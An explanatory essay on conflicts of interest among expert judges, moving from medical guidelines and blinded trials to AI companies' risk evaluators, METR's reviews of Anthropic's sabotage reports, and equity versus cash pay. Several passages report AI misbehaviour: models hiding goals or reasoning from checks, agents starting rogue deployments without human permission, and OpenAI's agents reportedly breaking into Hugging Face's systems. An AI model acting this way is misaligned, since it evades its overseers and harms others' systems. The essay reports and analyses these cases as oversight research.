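Doctors often rely on written advice, such as clinical guidelines on when to use a drug. Nejstgaard and colleagues reviewed 21 studies that compared such documents with and without financial conflicts among their authors, committee members or funders. In the table, a ratio of 1.26 means documents with a conflict favoured the product 1.26 times as often as documents without one.

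| Type of document | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four combined | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

Every ratio is above 1, but none of the first four is statistically significant on its own. The combined figure is significant, although the researchers decided to calculate it only after seeing the data. Opinion pieces have the highest ratio, as one would expect if bias grows when an author has more freedom to interpret the evidence, but their interval is so wide that this could be due to chance.

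The studies also have the same weakness as the committee votes. In 15 of the 21, the documents with and without conflicts of interest could have differed in other important ways, such as discussing different drugs. If companies pay more experts to advise on promising drugs, those drugs will receive more praise from paid experts, and that praise may be accurate.

Undisclosed ties could make the association look weaker than it is. Eleven of the studies relied only on what the documents disclosed, and *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a review which found that 32 per cent of guideline authors had undisclosed financial conflicts. Some of the documents counted as independent therefore probably were not, which would shrink the difference between the two groups.

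Even a guideline author who really has no financial ties depends on evidence that other people produced. Nejstgaard and colleagues cite an earlier review in which industry-funded studies, mainly clinical trials, reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often as other studies (1.19 to 1.51). The New England branch manager was in a similar position when she approved loans based on her officers' reports.

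### Attachment to a therapy

Psychotherapy trials can be used to study researchers' attachment to a treatment where fewer large financial interests are involved. Researchers who compare two talking therapies often practise one of them, and may have helped to invent it. Their preference for one of the treatments is called "researcher allegiance". A successful therapy can still bring its inventor book sales, training fees and grants, but most of these trials don't affect any company's share price.

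Early estimates of the effect were very large. Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues (2016) repeat a 1999 figure that researchers' allegiances explained 69 per cent of the variation in results. If that were right, the researchers' preferred therapy would predict a trial's outcome better than all other factors combined.

Later work suggests a weaker link. *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) combined existing reviews covering 30 meta-analyses and found a moderate, fairly robust association between allegiance and outcome, according to the Society of Clinical Psychology's *The Problem of Researcher Allegiance in Psychotherapy Research*. A moderate correlation is conventionally about 0.3, which would explain around 9 per cent of the variation in outcomes.

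The blog post *allegiance effects* (2016) reports that, in the same overview, reviewers who already believed in the allegiance effect were more likely to find evidence of it.

Causation could also run the other way. A researcher may prefer cognitive therapy because earlier trials convinced her that it works, and then find again that it works. Munder, Flückiger and colleagues tested this explanation in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?* If it were right, allegiance and outcome would have been unrelated in their data, but they found a substantial association. They concluded that allegiance biases results, partly because evidence from other fields shows that researchers' preferences have this effect. Nobody had assigned the preferences at random, so the conclusion is less secure than it is for the debaters or the forensic experts.

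Some of the bias may arise before anyone judges the results. Munder, Gerger and colleagues (2011), in *Testing the allegiance bias hypothesis*, examined 79 comparisons of therapies for depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. As *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* explains, researchers' allegiance to a therapy was more strongly associated with the outcome in the trials with poorer methods. A researcher who favors one therapy might recruit committed therapists for it and give the rival to people who don't believe in it. The rival would then help patients less, and even a neutral assessor would report that it did worse.

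An AI company could make a similar mistake when it tests a model. If its best engineers spend six months on the safeguards and two people spend a week trying to break them, the safeguards will look strong. A disinterested judge can't correct for this unless she knows how hard the testers tried.

A correlation between researchers' preferences and their trial results can't be compared with a ratio of committee votes, so we can't tell from these studies whether attachment or money has the larger effect. Nejstgaard and colleagues report one comparison in the same units. In a single study of 12 breast cancer screening guidelines, panels that included a radiologist, a doctor who reads the scans, recommended routine screening 2.10 times as often as panels without one (0.92 to 4.77). The corresponding ratio for financial conflicts in guidelines was 1.26 (0.93 to 1.69).

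With only 12 guidelines, the difference between 2.10 and 1.26 could easily be chance. Radiologists also earn part of their living from screening and may know more about what scans can detect, so the larger ratio may not come only from attachment to their specialty. Still, panel members who sell all their shares in drug and device companies can still believe in their own specialty.

### When the judge doesn't know which answer to want

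Clinical trials often guard against bias with blinded assessment, which doesn't require anyone to know where the bias comes from. The person who judges whether a patient has improved doesn't know whether that patient received the new treatment. Even if she owns shares in the manufacturer, has spent ten years developing the drug and will be promoted if it succeeds, she doesn't know which patients to rate generously.

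Suppose that 50 per cent of patients on a new drug improve, compared with 40 per cent on a placebo. An assessor who wants the drug to succeed and knows who took it might raise the log-odds of rating those patients "improved" by 0.45. She would then report that 61 per cent of them had improved, and the drug's advantage would grow from 10 points to 21. If she doesn't know who took the drug, she raises the log-odds by the same amount for both groups. She then reports 61 per cent for the drug and 51 per cent for the placebo, and the gap is still 10 points.

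*Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that, for subjective outcomes with a yes-or-no answer, unblinded assessment multiplied the odds ratio for the treatment by 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96), a reduction of about 0.45 in the log odds ratio. In these studies, a lower odds ratio means a more successful treatment. If blinded assessors found that a treatment multiplied the odds of a bad outcome by 0.80, unblinded assessors would typically put the figure at about 0.51. The review also found that unblinded assessment exaggerated treatment effects on subjective rating scales, by 0.23 standard deviations (0.06 to 0.40).

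The same review compared trials with and without blinded assessors, combining objective and subjective outcomes, and found practically no effect, with a ratio of 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13). Objective outcomes, such as death, leave little room for bias. Trials also differ in many other ways that could hide the effect of blinding.

Having blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same patients in the same trial is better than comparing different trials. *The impact of blinding on trial results* found three studies that did this for yes-or-no outcomes, and concluded with moderate certainty that unblinded assessors probably overestimate the benefits. It had low confidence in comparisons between different trials.

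The shift of 0.45 in log-odds is close to the 0.40 for committee members with a tie only to the sponsor. This doesn't mean that money explains nearly all of the bias that blinding removes, because the first figure describes ratings of patients and the second votes on drugs. Much of the committee figure may also be due to which doctors companies choose to pay.

Blinding removes several influences at once, so its effect doesn't show how much each one contributed. One of these influences is expectation. An assessor who knows that a patient took an effective drug has good reason to expect improvement, and could read an ambiguous scan as showing it even without caring about the result. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* argues that the potential for bias exists throughout a trial, and that no statistical method can reliably correct for bias once it has occurred. This is a good reason to use blinding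 even if nobody knows whether assessors' shares or their hopes bias them more.

Patients with no financial interest in a manufacturer can still report larger benefits from a treatment when they know they are getting it. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* describes a review in which patients who knew which treatment they were getting reported benefits 0.56 standard deviations larger than patients who didn't know. The patients had a stake in whether the treatment worked because they wanted to get better. Some may really have felt better because they expected to, so not all of the difference is necessarily an error of judgment.

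Clinical trials have a comparison group, so an assessor's general optimism raises both groups' ratings and cancels out when they are compared. It would not cancel out if she had to say how many patients on the drug had improved. Someone judging one AI model's absolute risk also has no comparison group, so hiding the model's name from her would not remove her general optimism.

### Should a belief count as a conflict of interest?

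If attachment biases experts as money does, medical bodies could treat it the same way, by making them declare it or excluding them from decisions. Doctors disagree about whether medical bodies should do this.

Those in favour can point to the usual definitions. The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, defined a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* quotes this definition and counts intellectual investments as well as financial ones. According to *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, a framework published in 2022 also includes professional status and intellectual interests.

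*The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines* argues that an expert on a guideline panel can cite her own research, which may help her win grants and advance her career. It also quotes a warning that researchers who have staked their careers on a theory are likely to resist accepting that they spent their lives on "a null field", one with no real effects to find. An expert in that position may have far more to lose than a colleague who once accepted $2,000 for a lecture.

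On the other side, Nejstgaard and colleagues think it is a problem to call beliefs and schools of thought conflicts of interest, because every researcher has them. In their review, they counted specialty and academic interests as possible non-financial conflicts, but left out religious beliefs, personal experience of an illness, and sex or ethnicity, even when the original studies had counted them. A rule that treated experience of an illness as a conflict could bar a patient from advising on her own disease.

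Financial and non-financial interests also call for different remedies. A committee can ask a member to sell her shares, or replace her with an equally good expert who has none, but it can't find an expert who has no opinions. Somebody who has never formed a view about a drug may not know enough to judge it. Nejstgaard and colleagues suggest studying whether choosing panel members with a wide range of skills, rather than mainly specialists in the subject, would help manage non-financial interests.

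A middle position treats financial conflicts and intellectual bias as separate concerns but takes both seriously. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a chapter on the FDA's committees, discusses financial conflicts at length and uses the separate term "intellectual bias" for members who hold a view too strongly. According to GAO, the FDA's current rules similarly require the agency to check members' finances and to look for anything that could make a member appear to lack impartiality.

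The disagreement is mostly about what the rules should be, and less about whether attachment can bias people. Nejstgaard and colleagues consider the effect of non-financial interests on recommendations uncertain, not disproved. How the rules define a conflict of interest still matters for AI companies. If every strong opinion counts as a conflict, a company can leave its risk judges' equity alone on the grounds that they are all conflicted anyway. But a company can also exploit a definition that counts only money, by buying back the judges' shares and then describing them as free of conflicts even though they built the model.

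## AI companies: insiders with equity and evaluators without it

Outside evaluators normally own no shares in the AI company they assess and did not help build its models. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. If owning shares makes Anthropic's staff far too optimistic, METR should often disagree with them.

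### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR has reviewed two Anthropic reports on sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. It has also reviewed Anthropic's case that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The table compares Anthropic's conclusions with METR's in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

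| Danger | Anthropic's conclusion | METR on the conclusion | METR on the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low but not fully negligible | Agrees | Mostly adequate, but overconfident in places |
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Agrees | Several supporting claims are weak |
| Opus 4.6 automating research | Very low | Agrees, because of outside evidence | Does not adequately support the conclusion |

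In October 2025, METR's main objection was that Opus 4 might be following bad aims by something like instinct, without this becoming obvious in Anthropic's tests. METR thought this was unlikely, and the possibility lowered METR's confidence in the conclusion only slightly.

METR had more doubts by March 2026. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the company's checks, but METR rated itself "uncertain" about that. It knew of minor misbehaviour that the checks had missed, so they might have missed something worse. METR said it would have been less confident in the overall conclusion if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

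METR disagreed with Anthropic most sharply about automated research, where Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The staff had to judge whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so it would have covered estimates as far apart as 1 and 45 per cent.

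Five of the 16 initially gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or changed their minds, although one never directly answered the question. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But Anthropic made the same mistake as an evaluator who reruns only the alarming tests. It followed up selectively, so anyone who gave a reassuring answer because they misread the question probably went uncorrected.

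The staff also knew from the survey's introduction that their answers were one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had crossed a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR thought this could plausibly have made them more likely to give answers that kept the model below the threshold.

METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research.

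### Why the agreement is hard to interpret

Anthropic and METR express their conclusions in words, and the same words can cover very different risks. Most people would call both a 0.1 per cent and a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe "very low", so METR could agree with an insider whose shares had led her to halve her estimate of the risk.

The two sides also had different evidence. Anthropic knew more about its models, while METR wrote its 2026 reviews later and could see what had happened after the release. METR depended on Anthropic for much of its other information, much as the New England branch manager depended on her loan officers. In 2025 METR wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published.

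The published reviews understate how much the two sides disagreed at first, because Anthropic revised its reports after seeing METR's comments. An earlier version of the 2025 review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 and 9. In 2026, METR also dropped some objections because Anthropic gave it more information in private, and METR decided that it had been too worried.

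In 2025, Anthropic corrected a favorable claim about its training after METR asked for details. The company had told METR that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, which matters because such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. When Anthropic looked again, it found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Motivated reasoning could produce a mistake like this, but someone with no shares could also make it by not searching thoroughly enough.

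Even a clear gap between METR's and Anthropic's judgments wouldn't isolate the effect of equity. METR's staff chose to work for an organisation that looks for signs of losing control of AI, so they may have been more worried from the start. They also have no reason to defend models they didn't build. Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team would make a better comparison with METR, because both had the job of criticising Anthropic's first sabotage report. Anthropic (2025) published both reviews with the report. If both teams had written down a probability before talking to the people who wrote the report, the difference would be better evidence of the effect of working for Anthropic, though still not of the effect of owning shares.

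Anthropic also had some control over what METR published. In 2025 it checked the review for confidential information and changed nothing. For both 2026 reviews it had a general right to veto publication, and METR knew this while writing them. Anthropic didn't use the veto, and a review that never appeared would have looked suspicious because METR was free to tell people that one was under way.

### A report on four companies

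METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it highly robust against efforts to detect and stop it. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months.

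This doesn't conflict with Anthropic's "very low", though it sounds more worrying, because a small rogue deployment that the company soon finds and shuts down isn't a catastrophe. To learn whether shareholders judge the danger differently, we would need staff at the four companies to answer METR's question themselves.

The companies could redact information about themselves but had no right to approve this report. They could also withdraw unannounced at any point before they approved the release of their non-public information. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew after seeing METR's findings.

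METR acknowledges that needing the companies' cooperation affected its report. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment, and it set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, but it stands by its conclusions. One commenter on the report thought that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. If so, evaluators have a reason to be lenient even if they own no shares.

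### Who pays the evaluators

Donations pay for most of METR's work. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses a significant amount of free access to their models. It can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies or donations made at their direction, and it promises to disclose in its assessments any conflict of interest it hasn't been able to remove.

The rule on employees' donations addresses a growing worry that evaluators could gain from a high share price without owning any shares. Anthropic's staff have pledged shares to charity that, with the company's match, came to about $76 billion. Some of that money may go to AI safety organisations, and evaluators may hope to receive some of it. Even a tiny fraction would matter to them, because they are small. One ten-thousandth of $76 billion is $7.6 million, about as much as the AI Verification and Evaluation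 Research Institute (AVERI) had raised when it launched in January 2026.

AVERI does accept some of this money. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that its donors include current and former employees of frontier AI companies, though not executives. AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee, said that these donors "would love to see more accountability". He may well be right, since someone can own shares in a company and still want stricter audits of it. But a donor who owns shares will probably give more when they do well, whatever she hopes AVERI will find.

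According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, AVERI refuses money from AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of models from six developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It didn't plan to carry out audits when it launched, but by August it had tested a Google model as an unpaid pilot. Nobody published a safety score, so we can't compare AVERI's judgment of the model with Google's.

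Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, by contrast generally charges the companies it evaluates a market rate, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses any payment that depends on the result, and it removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation. Apollo's evaluators are therefore close to what Scholl wants, judges with a salary and no stake in the share price. But the hired agents in the accounting study weren't neutral even when they were paid a flat fee, and Apollo has a reason to want its clients to come back.

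FAR.AI, another nonprofit, caps revenue from for-profit AI developers at 10 per cent of its total to limit its dependence on them, according to its *We are committed to transparency*. It has turned down contracts that restricted its right to publish, but confidentiality agreements often prevent it from discussing its tests of unreleased models. The safeguards it lists cover the organisation's income but not its employees' shares.

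An evaluator's staff may also have their own financial interests. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR has to compete directly with AI companies for talent and is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Some candidates will have worked at those companies and may still own shares in them. Others may hope to work there later, at a much higher salary.

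### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with roughly the access of an employee, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. These evaluators could allow a fairer comparison with insiders than earlier reviewers did, because they would see much of the same evidence.

Anthropic has gone further in keeping the promise. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic has given up its veto over what they publish about risks, incidents and its practices. It can still require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly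 object to them without revealing the redacted material.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel isn't perfect. One difference is that regulators choose the examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR.

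Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of the August 2026 risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, has a commercial interest in Anthropic's success. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluations and that the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture could therefore comply with a ban on owning shares and still earn more when Anthropic does well. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

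OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of what Altman promised, because the evaluators don't get the same access as employees. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't request removals simply because a finding is unfavourable.

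Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Apollo's own rules should keep anyone with OpenAI shares off the team. It isn't clear whether OpenAI requires the same of all four organisations.

The companies still decide whom to invite and what to show them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI discussed that in its own account. OpenAI later fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information.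 According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, some staff may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

Working inside a company could also change what the evaluators believe. At Google, people's bets came to resemble those of the colleagues who sat near them. METR's six employees now share an office with the people whose judgments they check, and they may become more optimistic, with or without good reason. Asking them for numerical estimates when they arrive and again every few months would at least show whether their views are moving towards those of Anthropic's staff.

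### Warnings from people with shares

Many shareholders have warned the public about AI, which would be unlikely if equity made people blind to danger. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies signed a public statement on the pace of AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list of signatories as of 28 July, when it had 1,134 entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Amodei and Jared Kaplan signed despite their very large stakes in Anthropic.

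Signing probably cost most of them very little. Suppose an employee has $2 million in shares, and her company's share price would fall by 10 per cent if the industry slowed down. If her signature raises the chance of a slowdown by one in ten thousand, it costs her $20 on average. In the earlier example, delaying a release cost an evaluator with the same holding $20,000. A slowdown might not hurt her company at all if it held back competitors too.

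Signing could still have damaged someone's career, and 267 of the signatories, nearly a quarter, stayed anonymous. Some may have feared their employer, while others may just have wanted privacy. The career risk was presumably smaller at Anthropic, since its chief executive, Amodei, also signed. Amodei himself could have lost more by signing, because his signature carries more weight with governments and investors.

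The list is therefore good evidence that people can own shares and worry publicly about AI in general. It is much weaker evidence of whether they judge their own company's next model fairly, because a person can believe that the industry is moving too fast and still accept a little too readily that a particular release is safe. The list also doesn't show how much equity each signer holds. If researchers knew the holdings of everyone invited to sign, they could check whether people with more equity signed less often than colleagues in similar jobs.

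Jacob Coxon, one of the signatories from Anthropic, later resigned after four months at the company. He left in September, two months before any of his equity would have vested. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. In his resignation post he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Coxon still had a financial interest, because he owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. Like the evaluator in the earlier example who kept her old OpenAI shares, he had a financial reason to be hardest on Anthropic's own failings. But he said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and his main warning was about the whole industry, including OpenAI. If governments acted on that warning, his remaining shares would probably lose value.

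His case counts against the idea that the prospect of equity always silences people, since he reached his conclusion while he still expected to receive some. But we can't tell how common people like him are, because a researcher who quits with a dramatic warning can attract wide attention (his post had more than 115 million views), while we don't hear about colleagues who had the same doubts and talked themselves out of them. We also don't know whether he would have spoken sooner or more strongly if Anthropic had paid him only in cash.

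### Boards and trustees without shares

In November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive. Three of the four directors who voted to remove him were outsiders with no shares in the company, and the fourth, Ilya Sutskever, was its chief scientist. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Many of them were waiting for a share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

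Altman's removal doesn't clearly show that people without shares put safety first while people with shares protected their money. The board's stated reason was that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. WilmerHale, the law firm that later investigated for OpenAI, concluded that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. If that is right, the directors weren't judging AI risk when they removed him. Altman had no direct equity in OpenAI, while Sutskever, who presumably had a financial stake as a senior employee, first voted to remove him and then signed the employees' letter.

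Even if the dispute had been about safety, Altman's removal alone couldn't show that the directors' lack of equity caused it. They also worked outside the company, had a legal duty to its charitable mission and had their own history with Altman. No similar board with shares faced the same facts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a board without shares would have removed him 30 per cent of the time and an otherwise identical board with shares 20 per cent of the time. Then two out of three removals by boards without shares would have happened even if the directors had held shares, and we couldn't tell whether the actual removal was one of them.

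The employees' reaction is just as hard to interpret. They had money at stake, but they may also have been loyal to Altman, afraid that the company would collapse or reluctant to refuse when their colleagues were signing. Money about to be paid out doesn't seem to have been the only reason. Only about 9 per cent of all employees didn't sign, so if a fifth of the staff were too new to take part in the share sale, for example, more than half of those newcomers must have signed. They may still have hoped to sell shares later.

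Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the trustees had not done so for the August 2026 report and thinks they should at least do so next time. They may have found the report convincing, or lacked the time or technical knowledge to see what an outsider might find. Having no shares gives trustees one less reason to leave a report alone, but they still need a reason to challenge it.

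### The missing comparison

No known study assigns AI risk judges to be paid in cash or equity and compares their verdicts on the same evidence. METR's reviews come closest to comparing judges with and without a stake, but those judges also differ in who employs them, what they know and whether they helped build the model.

There is also usually no outcome that would show who was right. The survey of Anthropic's staff is a partial exception, because they were predicting what would happen in the next three months. As far as METR could tell by the spring, the reassuring answers had been right, even though the survey was a poor way to get them. But the result doesn't show whether a 1 per cent estimate was better than a 45 per cent one, and predicting what a model can do is different from predicting whether it will cause a catastrophe.

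METR also complained that Anthropic had made few falsifiable predictions about long tasks. If employees with large equity holdings, employees with small ones and METR's staff all made more such predictions, and gave percentages instead of ticking a box, researchers could compare their accuracy within a few months. The comparison would show whether shareholders underestimate what their models can do, but not whether they also underestimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

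## Side effects of cash pay and remedies for the other biases

An evaluator who gives up her shares loses one way to show that she is sincere. If she owns $2 million of her company's stock and recommends that the company stop selling its main model, her colleagues can see that her advice would cost her most of that money. An evaluator paid only a salary risks her job by giving the same advice, but she has much less to lose.

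Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, raised this in reply to Scholl as the strongest objection he knew of. Economists would call the shareholder's warning a costly signal, because someone who didn't believe it would be unwilling to lose money by giving it. Greenblatt's second point was that colleagues may see an evaluator with an ordinary pay package as one of their own, and accept an expensive decision from her more readily. An evaluator whom the company sets apart might start to feel part of a rival tribe of AI safety people.

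### What a warning is worth

Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, an invented figure. An evaluator who owns shares in the company warns it only when she is very sure, while an evaluator paid in cash does so on weaker evidence.

| | Evaluator with shares | Evaluator paid in cash |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models she warns about | 60% | 90% |
| Safe models she warns about | 5% | 15% |
| Chance a model is dangerous if she warns | 57% | 40% |
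| Chance a model is dangerous if she doesn't | 4.5% | 1.3% |

If the company stops whenever its evaluator warns it, cash pay prevents more disasters but also blocks more safe models. But if the evaluator's colleagues act only on warnings that are more likely to be right than wrong, they would listen to an evaluator who holds shares and ignore one paid in cash. Switching to cash pay would then reduce the share of dangerous models the company catches from 60 per cent to zero.

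Owning shares makes a warning costly to an evaluator only when the warning would badly hurt the share price. A three-week delay might cost her $20,000, which won't impress colleagues who know she has $2 million. But the shares can still bias her assessment of every model. Greenblatt also noted that her willingness to lose money is a weaker signal if everyone knows she doesn't care about money, although that reputation might itself make her more credible.

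One objection to Greenblatt was that an evaluator should estimate the risk as objectively as she can, and the company should then do whatever it has already decided to do at that level of risk. On this view, if the outcome depends on how loyal she seems or how much she sacrificed, the company's system for managing risk is broken.

Greenblatt agreed, but he doesn't expect companies to have a system that works, and he thinks even a well-run company would find it tricky to decide its responses in advance. He still concluded that AI companies should ideally pay risk evaluators in cash. He isn't confident that every evaluator is incorruptible and cares only about the good of the world. If he were, he would consider equity a good choice.

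### A judge whom the company can ignore

Even if cash pay removes all of a judge's bias, the company's decision may stay the same. Suppose it raises her estimate of the risk from 5 to 10 per cent, which is what the evidence supports. The chief executive still owns his shares and puts the risk at 2 per cent. He averages the two estimates in log-odds, giving hers a quarter of the weight, so his final figure rises from 2.5 to 3.0 per cent. If the company's limit is 5 per cent, he releases the model either way.

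A veto would make her harder to ignore, but colleagues can still resist it. Engineers might be slow to send her documents, or executives might replace her when her term ends. Employees can also threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did in 2023 after the board removed Sam Altman.

One forum commenter predicted that Anthropic's leaders would face a similar revolt if they knowingly reduced the value of the shares, for instance by slowing down for safety. The commenter reasoned that Anthropic seemed to pay about as much as OpenAI, whereas people who cared a great deal about safety should have been willing to work there for less. But the commenter acknowledged that a company that recruits only people worried about safety has fewer candidates, so it may have to pay more to attract them, which could hide their willingness to accept less.

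Paying evaluators in cash therefore helps most when a company's decision-makers have trouble learning about dangers, and least when they learn about them but proceed anyway. In the latter case, the company needs to limit who can overrule the evaluators, or remove equity from the people who can.

### One employee's reasons for taking the equity

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who went to work at Anthropic, also replied to Scholl. He accepts that equity creates a conflict of interest, especially for leaders, who have the most shares and the most influence. Equity can distort what employees believe and make the best choice for them differ from the best choice for the world. He thinks turning equity down would solve much of this, though a person might still keep quiet to protect a cash salary.

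He planned to take the equity anyway, at least for now. He could give some of the money away, and he suspected that many people who shared his altruistic aims should be glad that some Anthropic employees had accepted shares, depending on how much those employees donated and to what. He also gave weight to ordinary reasons for wanting the money, such as security, helping his family, perhaps having children, and the freedom to change careers or pay for his own projects.

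The argument from donations depends heavily on how much influence the employee has. Suppose she gives away $5 million and every $5,000 saves a life, so her gift saves 1,000 people. Her biased judgment would cancel this benefit, on average, if it added one in eight million to the probability of a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people. An employee who fixes the billing software probably has no such effect, but one who decides whether to release a dangerous model could easily have a larger one.

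Carlsmith intends to reconsider as he learns more about his role, and to sell or give up the equity if he changes his mind. That is reasonable, but the shares could influence the later decision too, since he would be judging whether his own stake matters while he still had it. (As he points out, he has a conflict of interest even before the shares vest, because he expects to receive them if he stays.)

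### Who would take the job

Carlsmith distinguishes four policies that people often confuse, and each would attract different applicants. A company could pay all its employees in cash. It could pay only its safety staff in cash, matching the total value of their colleagues' pay. It could pay safety staff substantially less than other researchers. Or it could leave pay unchanged while people informally pressure safety staff to accept large cuts.

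Paying everyone in cash would do the most to reduce colleagues' possible resistance to a verdict, but it would also be the most expensive option, and people who hope to get rich from shares would probably go to a competitor. One commenter on Scholl's proposal suggested "windfall equity" instead, which would pay out only if the company or the world built AI that was safe and hugely beneficial. This would reward employees for avoiding disaster, but it might not make them better judges of danger. In the Mayraz formula, a prize that depends on AI being safe gives its holder a stake in the facts, so a wishful thinker would have another motive to believe that AI is safe.

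Replacing safety staff's equity with cash of equal value would cost much less. Another commenter said in 2024 that the large companies paid mid-level engineers and researchers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing $600,000 of equity with cash for each of 50 evaluators would cost $30 million a year. Anthropic had more than 4,000 times that amount in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

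But applicants disagree about how much cash the equity is worth. Someone who expects the shares to double values $600,000 in equity at $1.2 million and would see $600,000 in cash as a pay cut, while someone who expects them to halve would see it as a raise. Cash pay should therefore attract people who are more doubtful about the company's prospects. They may also be more doubtful about its safety claims, although a person can think a company is both overpriced and careful.

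Carlsmith worries that if safety staff earn less, strong researchers who care somewhat about safety but also about money will choose to make models more powerful instead. He thinks many strong AI researchers may fit this description. The safety team would be left with the people most worried about AI and some who were already rich. It would be less tempted by money but probably smaller, and it might overestimate the risks. Informal pressure to take a pay cut would select people in a similar way and would create a further problem, since staff who felt guilty enough to take the cut would work beside others who hadn't.

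METR's experience suggests that high salaries don't guarantee that an organization can hire enough evaluators. METR offers no equity in an AI company, and it advertises "base salaries competitive with top AI labs". Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* cites a Business Insider interview in which Beth Barnes said METR had struggled to hire enough researchers even though it had raised plenty of money. It had around 35 employees at the time and advertised salaries of up to $503,000.

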